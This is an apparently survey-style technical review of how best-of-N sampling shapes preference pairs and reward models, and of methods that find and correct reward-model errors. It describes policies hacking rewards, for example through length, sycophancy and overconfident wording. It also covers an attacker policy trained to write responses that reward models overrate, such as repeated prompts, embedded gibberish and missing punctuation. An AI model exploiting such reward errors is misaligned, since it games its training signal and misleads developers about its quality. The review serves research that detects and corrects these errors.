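Suppose the policy can give only four responses, each with probability 1/4. From worst to best, their quantiles are 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. For N = 4, the fourth powers of these quantiles are 1/256, 16/256, 81/256 and 256/256. Subtracting the previous value from each, starting with 0, gives best-of-4 probabilities of 1/256, 15/256, 65/256 and 175/256. A response's score is the log of the ratio of this probability to its original probability, 64/256. The best response scores log(175/64) = 1.01 and the second-best scores log(65/64) = 0.02, a gap of 0.99. The gap between the bottom two is log 15 = 2.71. The table also gives the gaps for other values of N.

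| Gap in learned score | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and second | 0.34 | 0.99 | 4.59 |
| Second and third | 0.51 | 1.47 | 6.49 |
| Third and worst | 1.10 | 2.71 | 11.09 |

The ranking is the same in every column, but the spacing doesn't reflect how much the responses differ in quality, because the calculation used only the order of their true scores. Three excellent answers and one piece of gibberish would produce the same table as four answers spaced evenly from good to bad.

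Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) derived the same formula in *BOND*, a method for training a policy to imitate best-of-N. They showed that best-of-N gives the policy that KL-penalised reinforcement learning would reach if the reward were roughly the logarithm of a response's quantile and $\beta$ were $1/(N-1)$. The gaps are uneven because the logarithm is steep near zero and flatter near one. This reward steers a policy away from bad responses more than it separates good ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this property and the reward's dependence on rank alone make it harder to hack.

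The spacing of the scores doesn't matter for best-of-N selection, which uses only their order, but it does for reinforcement learning, which also uses their size. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward for reinforcement learning should keep the right order and also reflect how large the quality gaps are. It describes GRPO, a common method that samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Applying this to one copy of each of the four responses turns the N = 4 scores into 1.11, 0.60, −0.16 and −1.55, from best to worst, and the N = 2 scores into 1.06, 0.61, −0.09 and −1.58. The normalisation removes nearly everything that the larger N added but leaves the uneven spacing in place. As a result, the third-best response gets almost no penalty, although it is below average in rank.

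Without normalisation, the wider gaps at large N could be an advantage. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model trains a policy slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write.

Losing the true spacing may also matter less than it seems. Wang and colleagues computed each response's reward from its rank alone, by counting how many others in its group it beat. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, the trained policy scored 41.3%, compared with 35.8% when the reward was the judge model's stated probability of preferring a response. But those probabilities are a poor guide to the size of a quality gap, so the comparison does not show how a reward with the correct spacing would have done.

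### Pairs from the same batch

Ordinary best-versus-random and best-versus-worst pairs take the rejected response from the chosen one's own batch. This small change removes the closed-form answer.

A fresh sample sometimes beats the best of N. If the policy has very many possible responses, this happens with probability 1/(N + 1), since each of the N + 1 samples is equally likely to be the best. These losses keep the learned reward gaps finite. In the example with N = 4, the best response wins 175 of every 240 comparisons with the second-best, or 73%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 73% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.99.

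When both responses in a pair come from the same batch, the better one is always the chosen one, because it was the best of the batch. A Bradley–Terry model can give that outcome a probability of 100% only if the gap between the two scores is infinite. Widening the gap always lowers the loss, so no finite set of scores minimises it. The scores that training produces therefore depend on something outside the data, such as a limit on their size or when the developer stops training.

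Pukdee and colleagues prove that the difference shrinks toward zero as N grows, provided the reward models have bounded scores and form a convex family (any weighted average of two of them is also in the family). For best-versus-random pairs, the average squared difference between the learned gaps and those learned with a fresh rejected response is at most a constant divided by N − 1. Upsets are rare at large N, so the two kinds of data are nearly the same. For best-versus-worst pairs, the comparison is with data whose rejected response is the worst of a separate batch of N, and the difference shrinks at least as fast as $\rho^N$ for some $\rho$ below 1.

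The exponential rate may not give a useful guarantee at any practical N. In the proof, $\rho$ is one minus the probability of the best or worst possible response, whichever is rarer. A language model gives any particular long text a tiny probability, so $\rho$ is extremely close to 1. The four scores in the example also span 22 points already at N = 16, and the span keeps growing, so no family with a fixed bound on scores can contain the exact log-ratio score at every N. The convergence is therefore between the best fits within the bound.

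### Wider margins, narrower coverage

A reward model trained on a finite number of pairs gets every gap between two responses' scores somewhat wrong. Two quantities from the earlier paper by Pukdee and colleagues determine how much these errors affect its rankings. The margin of a pair is the gap between its two target scores. If the error in the learned gap is smaller than the margin, the model still ranks the pair correctly. Connectivity describes how well the training pairs cover the test comparisons, and low connectivity allows larger errors.

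Margins grow in proportion to N. When the rejected response is a fresh sample, the margin between a better response $a$ and a worse response $b$ is

$$N \log\frac{F(a)}{F(b)} + \text{a term that stays bounded as } N \text{ grows}$$

In the four-response example, each extra sample eventually adds 0.29 to the margin between the top two responses and 0.69 to the margin between the bottom two. The rate for a response $a$ ranked above $b$ depends on what Pukdee and colleagues call between-mass, the share of the policy's ordinary responses that rank above $b$ and no higher than $a$. The margin grows quickly with N when many responses fall between the two, and barely grows when they are neighbours.

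Because of the logarithm, the same probability mass between two responses counts for more at the bottom of the ranking. The margin between responses at the 10th and 20th percentiles grows by 0.69 per sample, while the margin between those at the 80th and 90th grows by only 0.12. If the rejected response is the worst of N, the formula gets a second term that gives more weight to mass near the top, and both margins grow by about 0.81 per sample. Best-versus-worst pairs therefore have an advantage when the goal is to tell good responses from very good ones. In the four-response example at N = 4, using an independent worst-of-4 as the rejected response raises the margin between the top two from 0.99 to 3.70.

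Connectivity moves the other way. Write $\Delta_f$ for the gap that reward model $f$ assigns to a pair, $P$ for the distribution of training pairs and $Q$ for the distribution of test pairs. The connectivity of $P$ with respect to $Q$ is

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,\,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_P\left[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_Q\left[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\right]}$$

where $f$ and $g$ range over all the reward models that training could return. The numerator is how much two models disagree on the training pairs, and the denominator is how much they disagree on the test pairs. If some two models agree on everything in training and still disagree in the test, $\lambda$ is zero, and no amount of such data can show which of them is right.

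Coverage of the four responses narrows quickly as N grows. With ordinary best-versus-worst pairs, the best of the four is paired with the worst of the four in 17% of pairs at N = 2, 44% at N = 4 and 98% at N = 16. At N = 16, nearly all the data repeat that one comparison and the two middle responses almost never appear, so a flexible model could give them any scores with little effect on the loss. In this case, connectivity does shrink exponentially with N.

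Best-versus-random pairs keep more variety. At N = 16, the best response is the chosen one in 99% of pairs, but the rejected one varies among the other three. Pukdee and colleagues picture this as a star, with the best response at the centre and a line to each of the others. For the version with a fresh rejected response, their lower bound on connectivity falls exponentially with N, but their upper bound includes a term that does not fall. Connectivity may therefore fall exponentially, but their theorem does not establish that it does. The pairs in a star still show very little about how the other three responses compare with each other, only that they lose to the best one.

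The earlier paper offers some evidence that connectivity matters on real data. It trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts, using a strong reward model to provide the test labels. Anthropic's HH dataset had larger margins (10.8 against 8.8) than SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers, but less than a quarter of the connectivity, and its reward model was less accurate (74.0% against 78.4%). UltraFeedback's own training pairs had the second-highest connectivity and the largest margins, and their reward model was the most accurate, at 82.2%. This evidence is limited because the four datasets differ in many other ways and testing on UltraFeedback prompts favored UltraFeedback's own pairs.

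### Choosing N

Pukdee and colleagues combine the two quantities in a lower bound on accuracy. Its estimation-error term is proportional to $1/(N^2\lambda)$, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the number of pairs grows. Doubling N would cut this term to a quarter if connectivity stayed the same. If connectivity fell fourfold, the term would not change, and if it fell further, the term would grow. The bound has unknown constants and only guarantees a minimum accuracy, so it can't be used to find the best N for a given number of pairs. The researchers used experiments to study that question.

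The synthetic experiment used 16 equally likely responses and a small neural network as the true reward. A second network of the same design was trained on pairs in which the rejected response was freshly sampled. With few pairs, larger N gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs onwards, N = 2 matched or beat every larger N, and at 131,072 pairs its accuracy was up to 10 points higher than with N = 8.

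Upsets, pairs in which the rejected response is truly better than the chosen one, probably explain much of the early advantage of large N. With 16 equally likely responses, upsets make up 32% of the pairs at N = 2 and 9% at N = 8. The noise at N = 2 does a lot of harm when the dataset is small. In a large dataset it averages out, but the narrow coverage at N = 8 remains. Same-batch pairs have no upsets at any N, so this part of the result should not carry over to them.

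The second experiment was closer to practice. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered UltraFeedback prompts, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong public reward model, picked best-versus-random or best-versus-worst pairs. The learner was a single linear layer on top of a frozen copy of the Llama model. Larger N again helped when pairs were few. The learner reached the same accuracy with 2,048 pairs at N = 16 as with 8,192 pairs at N = 2, but the N = 16 data required twice as many generated responses (32,768 versus 16,384). Best-versus-worst pairs beat best-versus-random pairs when data were scarce and did about as well when data were plentiful. Three other base models showed the same broad pattern, with more variation between runs on small datasets.

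This time small N eventually matched large N but never did better. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that coverage matters less here because the test pairs were not spread evenly over all possible responses. The learner may also have contributed. A linear layer on a language model's features applies the same weights to every response, so a comparison between the best and worst responses also changes the scores of the ones in between. The small network in the synthetic test had only its training pairs to learn from, and the responses shared far fewer features, so it relied more on direct comparisons.

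Pukdee and colleagues advise using a large N when preference labels are scarce, and a small N when labels are plentiful, with the saved generation going into more pairs. The first half of this advice needs a correction, because a knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N, or 15 for N = 16. They give the figure as at most $\log_2 N$, rounded up, which is the number of rounds. If people compare two responses at a time, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 require 30,720 human judgements, against 8,192 for the N = 2 dataset that works equally well. Each of those judgements could also have served as a training pair. Large N saves human effort only where a person can pick the best of many at a glance, as they suggest for images, or where software does the picking.

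A second reason to doubt that extreme pairs are the best use of scarce labels is that their labels are easy to predict. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, consider a developer who must decide which pairs to send to annotators, whose answers are partly random. If the better response wins with probability $q$, the information in a comparison is proportional to $q(1-q)$ times the square of the difference between the two responses' features. Very different responses have a large feature difference, but $q$ is then close to 1, which makes $q(1-q)$ small. When a single feature accounts for the whole difference in reward, a comparison is most informative if the better response wins about 92% of the time.

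Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs, on two datasets and with three language models. Methods based on this information measure did best, both at ranking responses and at picking the best of 500. They also beat the rule of taking the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward, which is similar to best-versus-worst selection. The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because in Shen and colleagues' setting the label arrives after the pair has been chosen and may be a surprise, whereas best-of-N selection fixes the label by choosing the pair. Moderate gaps are the better choice when each label costs money and contains noise, but wide gaps do well if the selector is reliable and free.

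### Changing what the policy samples

Raising N widens every margin. To widen particular margins, a developer can change the base distribution so that more responses fall between those the reward model most needs to tell apart. For safety, Pukdee and colleagues recommend including plenty of mediocre responses, which lie between harmful and acceptable ones. For mathematics, they recommend including solutions that are nearly right.

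They tested this with 512 best-versus-random pairs at N = 4 on three datasets. Before selecting pairs, they made responses in one band of each prompt's reward scores either much more common or much rarer. The band covered 30 percentile points and was centred at the 15th, 30th, 50th, 70th or 85th percentile. Making a band more common raised its share of the samples from 30% to more than two-thirds.

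The clearest result was on safety, using PKU-SafeRLHF. Adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy the most, removing them lowered it, and adding high-scoring responses lowered it substantially. This fits the between-mass argument, but a simpler explanation also fits. The reward model is tested on recognising harmful responses, so a training set with more poor responses is more like the test.

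For mathematics, they used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and tested whether the reward model preferred a correct solution to the most convincing wrong one. Adding high-scoring responses lowered accuracy, as predicted. Removing responses from the middle band raised it, which is harder to reconcile with advice to sample more near-misses. Their explanation, which is reasonable but came after the result, is that the policy was already strong. Its typical response scored about 25, the same as the correct solutions in the test, while the wrong solutions averaged about 15, so the middle of the policy's range was too high to lie between them.

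On UltraFeedback, adding responses from the middle and upper bands lowered accuracy, and removing them raised it. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that general-purpose data should spread over the quality range, though they describe the supporting evidence from the score distributions as weaker. With ten reshaped versions per dataset, some pattern was likely to appear. The safety experiment is the only one of the three in which the best version was also the one the theory most directly predicted. Before reshaping the data, a developer would also need to know which comparisons matter and have a scorer good enough to find the right band.

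### When the selector is wrong

The whole analysis assumes that the selector never errs, and the experiments stay closer to that assumption than they appear to. On UltraFeedback, Skywork-Reward-V2 both picked the training pairs and labelled the test set. If it overrates long answers, a learner that also overrates them is marked correct. GSM8K had an independent answer key, which showed that the selector often scored wrong solutions above correct ones. Pukdee and colleagues kept a test pair only if the correct solution outscored the wrong one by at least 2 points, which removed the pairs that the selector had misranked.

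The reward model's accuracy also does not reliably predict how good the trained policy will be. The RewardBench 2 results suggested this, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes it.

Their results can therefore explain bias from coverage but not the winner's curse. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) examines the case where a learned reward model selects the response and its errors can be exploited, though it studies best-of-N as a way to answer users, not as a source of training pairs.

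The log-ratio formula, the preserved order and the growing margins also hold for the ranking given by any fixed reward model, even a fallible one, because the proofs don't require a ranking by true quality. The new reward model then learns the scoring model's order, including its mistakes, as in the earlier length example. A larger N widens the margins on the mistaken pairs at the same rate as on the correct ones, which makes the mistakes easier to learn from a small dataset.

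## Searching for a reward model's errors and training on them

Best-of-N selection can pass on a reward model's errors by putting responses that the reward model overrates in the chosen half of a pair. A developer can also search for such responses and put them in the rejected half, so that training on the pairs corrects the errors.

The hard part is finding the correct label for each pair. West-of-N could take its labels from the base model, but a search for a model's errors assumes the model's ranking is wrong, so the correct ranking must come from elsewhere. The methods below get it from a second reward model, a worked solution, or an existing human judgement.

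### An attacker that writes overrated responses

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Adv-RM. It uses reinforcement learning to train a separate policy, the attacker, to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores badly. The attacker can therefore learn to write responses too rare to turn up in ordinary sampling.

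Let $R_1$ be the reward model under attack and $R_2$ the second one, with both sets of scores rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $T(x)$ be the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary responses to prompt $x$. The attacker's reward for response $y$ is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

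The constant $C$ makes the second case always worse than the first, so the attacker gains nothing from text that both models score badly. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. Once a response clears the threshold, lowering its $R_2$ score by one point therefore increases the attacker's reward at least as much as raising its $R_1$ score by eight. With equal weights, the attacker could get a good reward from responses that both models score highly, as long as one scores them higher than the other.

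They first tested the attacker in a synthetic setup like that of Gao and colleagues, in which a reward model with 70 billion parameters stands in for people. An attack succeeded if $R_1$ scored the response above average while the large model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded on 93% of training prompts, the version with equal weights on 16%, and the version without the threshold on none.

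The attacker also found errors in three strong public reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave them to text without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between models, so a list of attacks that work on one reward model would do little to repair another.

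### About 1,000 pairs and two rounds

Bukharin and colleagues keep a response found by the search only if $R_1$ scores it above average and the two models' disagreement on it is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. Each response they keep becomes the rejected response in a pair. The chosen response is an ordinary one to the same prompt, and its $R_1$ score must also be above average so that a poor response isn't used as the good example.

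In every pair, $R_1$ scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one, whereas the base model already ranks a West-of-N pair confidently in the labelled order. A pair that a model ranks wrongly by 2 points adds about 17 times as much to the Bradley–Terry loss as one it ranks correctly by 2 points, so a fairly small number of wrongly ranked pairs can change a reward model noticeably.

Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of them to the original human pairs and train a new reward model from scratch. Adding more made the policy trained afterward worse. They suspect that the found responses are too similar, so adding more leads to overfitting.

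They then attack the new reward model and add the responses this second search finds. After two rounds the attacks no longer succeeded, and further rounds brought the trained policy almost no gain, so they stopped. A stronger attacker, or a different second reward model, might still find errors.

Adv-RM mostly delayed reward hacking during policy training. With human preference data and an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, training against the repaired reward model kept the policy above its starting quality for two to three times as many steps as conventional training. In the synthetic setup, where the conventional run peaked after 50 steps, Adv-RM raised the best quality reached only slightly. It would therefore mainly help developers who can't recognise the peak and stop there, by giving them many more steps before quality falls below its starting level.

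The repaired model's accuracy on RewardBench rose only slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. RRM, a method that uses less compute and makes extra pairs from responses to unrelated prompts, also did well, though its training runs were less stable.

### Whether the found response is really worse

Adv-RM assumes that a found response is worse than an ordinary one if the second reward model scores it very low. To check this in the synthetic setup, Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between the two reward models' disagreement and the large model's score. It was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among the attacker's responses. Disagreement is therefore a usable sign of low quality only when it is extreme, which supports the strict filter.

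Bukharin and colleagues also asked four people to compare found responses with ordinary ones, without saying which was which. Across 50 pairs for each reward model, the annotators judged the found response worse in 100% of pairs for the Skywork model, 83% for the 70B Nemotron model and 79% for the 340B one. The remaining pairs include ties and cases where the found response was better. Language-model judges were less consistent. On the 70B model's pairs, DeepSeek-R1 judged the found response worse in 71% of cases and Llama 405B in only 24%, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute partly to the judges making the same errors as the reward model.

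These rates are good for labels that cost nothing, but the people rated attacks on the three public models, not the roughly 1,000 pairs used in training. If the two lower rates also hold for those pairs, between 170 and 210 of them are wrong or tied.

Bukharin and colleagues do not discuss what happens when the attacker finds an unusual but good response, but the method's design suggests that training on it could make $R_1$ worse. Suppose $R_2$ was trained on few one-line answers and scores a correct one very badly, while $R_1$ rightly scores it well. The answer passes the threshold and the filter and enters the training data as a rejected response. Training then replaces $R_1$'s correct score with $R_2$'s error. Because $\lambda$ is so large, the search selects even more strongly for responses that $R_2$ underrates than for ones that $R_1$ overrates, so the winner's curse now applies to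 $R_2$.

Such mistakes would not average out like random label noise, since the attacker tends to repeat whatever earned a high reward. A policy trained later would get less reward for short correct answers and write fewer of them. Because the chosen response is always ordinary and the rejected one always strange, a reward model can also lower its loss by penalising anything unfamiliar. That would delay reward hacking without raising peak quality much. The experiments found roughly this pattern, although fixing real errors could also produce it. With only 1,000 pairs, it would be affordable to have people check them all, which would remove most of this doubt.

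The method also misses errors that both reward models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. In the synthetic setup, the two models learned from the same pairs in a different order, so any preference for long answers in those pairs would reach both. A long answer would then raise $R_2$ as well as $R_1$, and the attacker would lose reward by writing it. (The policies trained against the repaired model did show little growth in length.)

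### Searching for errors in single reasoning steps

Labels can be more definite in mathematics. A process reward model judges each step of a solution instead of the whole response. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one against a generator that rewrites correct steps into wrong ones. Each training item is a single step marked right or wrong, so there are no preference pairs.

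The generator gains 1 point for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, gets 0 for a wrong step that it rejects, and loses 1 if the step is still correct. The reward model gains 1 point for each correct verdict and loses 1 for each mistake. The two take turns, with five updates each. Half of the reward model's training items are correct steps from reference solutions. The other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model can still detect old kinds of error.

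Fixed rules label each rewritten step by comparing it with the reference step. They require the wording to stay close to the reference and compare the formulas, numbers and units. Such rules could mark a valid alternative step as wrong, but a step that keeps most of the reference wording and changes a number is rarely a valid alternative. An unusual but good response is therefore less likely to be mislabeled than in Adv-RM.

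The errors became subtler during training. In one problem, a die's faces change depending on whether the first roll is odd, which has probability 1/3. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it calculated both cases correctly but averaged them equally instead of weighting them by 1/3 and 2/3.

Juneja and colleagues used the finished reward model to guide four other language models through five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS, the best earlier way of training such a reward model, but the individual results they list give an average gain of only 2.3. The gain was largest on OlympiadBench, at about 5 points. On MATH500, which resembles the training data, accuracy fell by almost a point.

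The results were stronger in reinforcement learning. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 86.8% on MATH500 with the adversarially trained reward model, 83.0% with the ReST-MCTS reward model, and 80.0% when only the final answer earned a reward. On JEEBench, a set of entrance-exam questions, it scored 58.6%, 51.6% and 48.2%, respectively.

The reward model still missed errors in solutions that used a theorem whose conditions did not hold. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their 8-billion-parameter generator could rarely write such errors. Enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the reward model, which fits the idea that the range of errors the generator can write limits what the reward model can learn.

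### How strong length and style biases are

A developer can start from known biases, such as a preference for length, formatting or confident wording, instead of searching for unknown errors. How much these biases matter for selected pairs depends on how they are measured.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports how five reward models scored 64 responses to each of several hundred chat prompts. Across all prompts, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value. Within a single prompt it was much weaker. One Skywork model's correlation was +0.065, and another reward model's was −0.061, a slight preference for shorter answers. The overall figure is probably higher because some prompts both call for long answers and tend to get high scores.

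Selection compares responses to the same prompt, so the smaller figures apply. If the calculation from the earlier length example is repeated with a correlation of 0.065, the best of 64 samples is longer than the worst in 59% of pairs, compared with 95% in that example. Length bias in current reward models may therefore distort selected pairs much less than the example suggests, although an average over prompts can hide strong length preferences in opposite directions.

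Style bias looks more serious. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test, Arena-StyleConflict, from public human votes, using pairs in which style favors the response people rejected. Five reward models agreed with the human choice in only 33% of these pairs on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. Because the pairs were chosen for this conflict, the figure measures how strongly style sways the models when it misleads, but gives little indication of how often it does.

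### Pairs built around a named bias

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds a reward model's biases by testing explanations of its scores. The method trains a language model to look at two scored responses and describe what might have earned the higher score, such as "restates the user's question". Another model then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it. Even after training, fewer than half of the explanations passed.

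To count as a possible bias, an explanation also has to come from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with people. For one 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model, this process produced six biases:

- padding
- polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's details
- adding neighbouring topics
- assertive phrasing
- precise statements of uncertainty

He and colleagues then take existing human preference pairs and keep the chosen response unchanged. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response to add one bias, changing as little else as possible. A second GPT-4o call, given the two responses in random order, checks that the chosen one is still better and that only the rejected one shows the bias. For the Mistral model, 775 of about 3,000 rewrites passed the checks and a length limit.

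The label here is better supported than in Adv-RM, because people had already judged the rejected response to be worse and the rewrite adds only decoration. The label could still be wrong, because a precise statement of uncertainty can improve a response, and the same model both writes and checks the changes.

The training mix was half rewritten pairs and half ordinary ones. He and colleagues compared it with the same amount of ordinary data alone, using two benchmarks that measure resistance to superficial features.

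| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (8B) | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX (8B) | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| Mistral (7B) | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Mistral (7B) | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork (1.7B) | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
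| Skywork (1.7B) | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

Ordinary data accounts for more than half of the gain on RewardHackBench for every model. The rewritten pairs clearly improve the two weaker reward models but add almost nothing for Skywork, whose score on questions about sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) fell from 79.5% to 77.1%. He and colleagues did not train a policy against any of these models.

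The design can also overcorrect. In the rewritten pairs, the superficial feature appears only in rejected responses, so a reward model can lower its loss by penalising the feature as well as by ignoring it. The ordinary half of the data limits this but may not prevent it. Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to balance length in preference data that more than doubled the error rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Benchmarks in which the wrong response always has the superficial feature cannot reveal overcorrection, because a reward model that penalises the feature also scores well on them.

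BiasReducer uses rewritten responses too, but it does not train the reward model on them. Many reward models compute the final score as a weighted sum of internal features, $w \cdot h$. Liu and colleagues use natural differences and deliberate rewrites to learn how each of several attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, shows up in $h$. From this they estimate a direction $C$ for each attribute and change the weights to

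$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the direction has no effect on the scores the new weights produce, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it has half its original effect. Liu and colleagues choose the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs within a fixed limit. For each new dataset, they select the attributes that affect its scores most, without looking at which responses people preferred.

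They compared this editing with RRM and with fine-tuning on their own rewritten pairs. The table gives average accuracy over five reward models.

| Benchmark | Original | RRM | Rewritten pairs | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.9% |

Training on the rewritten pairs helped less than editing with BiasReducer, but BiasReducer had an advantage in this comparison because it adapts to each benchmark's responses, while the trained models stay fixed. A single edit chosen in advance gained 10.1 points on Arena-StyleConflict but only 1.0 on JudgeBiasBench, where training on the pairs gained 3.5.

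Liu and colleagues also trained two policies against the original and edited versions of the Mistral reward model, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the results. With the original reward model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy's responses grew from an average of 274 words to 331. With the edited model, they grew to 285 words, and the policy scored 0.04 instead of 0.08 for sycophancy and 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29 for quality. For a Llama policy, the edit reduced verbosity and sycophancy and left quality unchanged.

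### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that a policy that can no longer gain reward from one superficial feature may gain it from another instead, which they call reward bias substitution. Their main experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. They did four runs with no penalty and four with each of two penalty sizes.

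With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The policy's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

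They argue that expressing doubt takes extra words and that reward models already favour confident wording, so a length penalty encourages the policy to drop its caveats. This is plausible, but the rise in confidence is small compared with the fall in accuracy. The pressure to be brief may have harmed the answers directly, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

The model behind one of their proofs shows how a substitution can arise. Suppose a reward adds up three features of a response, which we can call length, confidence and quality, and the policy's ordinary responses follow a normal distribution with variance 1 for each. Let $\rho_{LC}$ be the correlation between length and confidence in those responses, and $\rho_{LQ}$ the correlation between length and quality. Removing length from the reward changes the trained policy's averages by

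$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. If shorter responses tend to be more confident, $\rho_{LC}$ is negative and confidence rises. If longer responses tend to be better, quality falls. Both changes depend on the policy's own responses, so a benchmark made of fixed responses gives the same result whether the correction helps or harms. The proof establishes that harm can go unseen in this way, and leaves open how often it happens.

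Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections by selecting the best of 64 responses. The first, a statistical adjustment for length, cut the overall correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, it gave three of the five reward models a preference for short answers that was stronger than their original length preference. The second, which removes a direction from the reward model's internal features much as BiasReducer does, improved the selected chat responses for four of the five. Such corrections can therefore work, but measuring the targeted bias on pooled data is a poor test of whether they do. None of the 30 earlier studies that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution.

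Of the methods above, BiasReducer is the most like the length penalty, because it removes named features from the reward. It also has the best evidence against substitution, since Liu and colleagues trained two policies and found that verbosity and sycophancy fell together without a loss of quality. They did not measure the policies' confidence or factual accuracy, which both got worse in the length-penalty experiment.

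The concern is less settled for RewardExplainer, which has only benchmark results. Its list of biases includes assertive phrasing, so it may prevent overconfidence from arising in the way Lamparth and colleagues found. But the list also includes precise statements of uncertainty, and penalising those could have the opposite effect by training a policy not to express uncertainty.

The argument applies less directly to the two adversarial methods, which do not remove a chosen feature. If Adv-RM's first round moves the reward model's errors elsewhere, the second round can find them, provided that the second reward model does not share them. The two models are most likely to share errors involving confidence and length, because both kinds can come from the human preference data they learn from. For the process reward model, the rules check correctness itself, and policies trained with it solved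 more problems on all five mathematics benchmarks, so any substitution did not lower accuracy there.

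## Direct preference optimisation with pairs from 5 to 400 samples

DPO trains the policy directly on the selected pairs, without a separate reward model that developers could test, attack and retrain first. Any bias that the selection added therefore goes into the model people will use.

Early DPO runs used human preference data, in which the responses usually came from other models. The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the data, and Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a policy can minimise it and still behave arbitrarily on other responses. If the data contain another model's answers, training mostly adjusts the probability of texts that the policy would rarely write. It changes the policy's usual answers only as far as this training generalises. DPO users therefore often sample both responses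 from the policy itself and label them with a reward model.

### Statistical rejection sampling

In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argued that preference pairs should ideally come from the policy DPO tries to estimate, which is the best policy under a KL penalty. Nobody has that policy before training, but it is known to give each response the starting policy's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. Their method, RSO, uses rejection sampling, which draws responses from an easier distribution and discards some at random so that the rest follow the desired one.

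1. Train a ranking model on human preference pairs. Comparing each response with one fixed baseline response turns its verdicts into a score $r$.
2. Draw 64 responses from the starting policy.
3. Accept each response with probability $\exp\big((r - r_{\max})/\beta\big)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the responses not yet accepted.
4. Go through the remaining responses again until eight have passed.
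5. Split the eight into four pairs and let the ranking model label each pair.

The acceptance probability in step 3 is the best policy's probability for a response divided by the starting policy's, then divided by the largest value this ratio takes. The ratio equals $\exp(r/\beta)/Z$, where $Z$ is the rescaling constant. $Z$ cancels in the second division, so the formula doesn't require computing it, which nobody can do for a language model.

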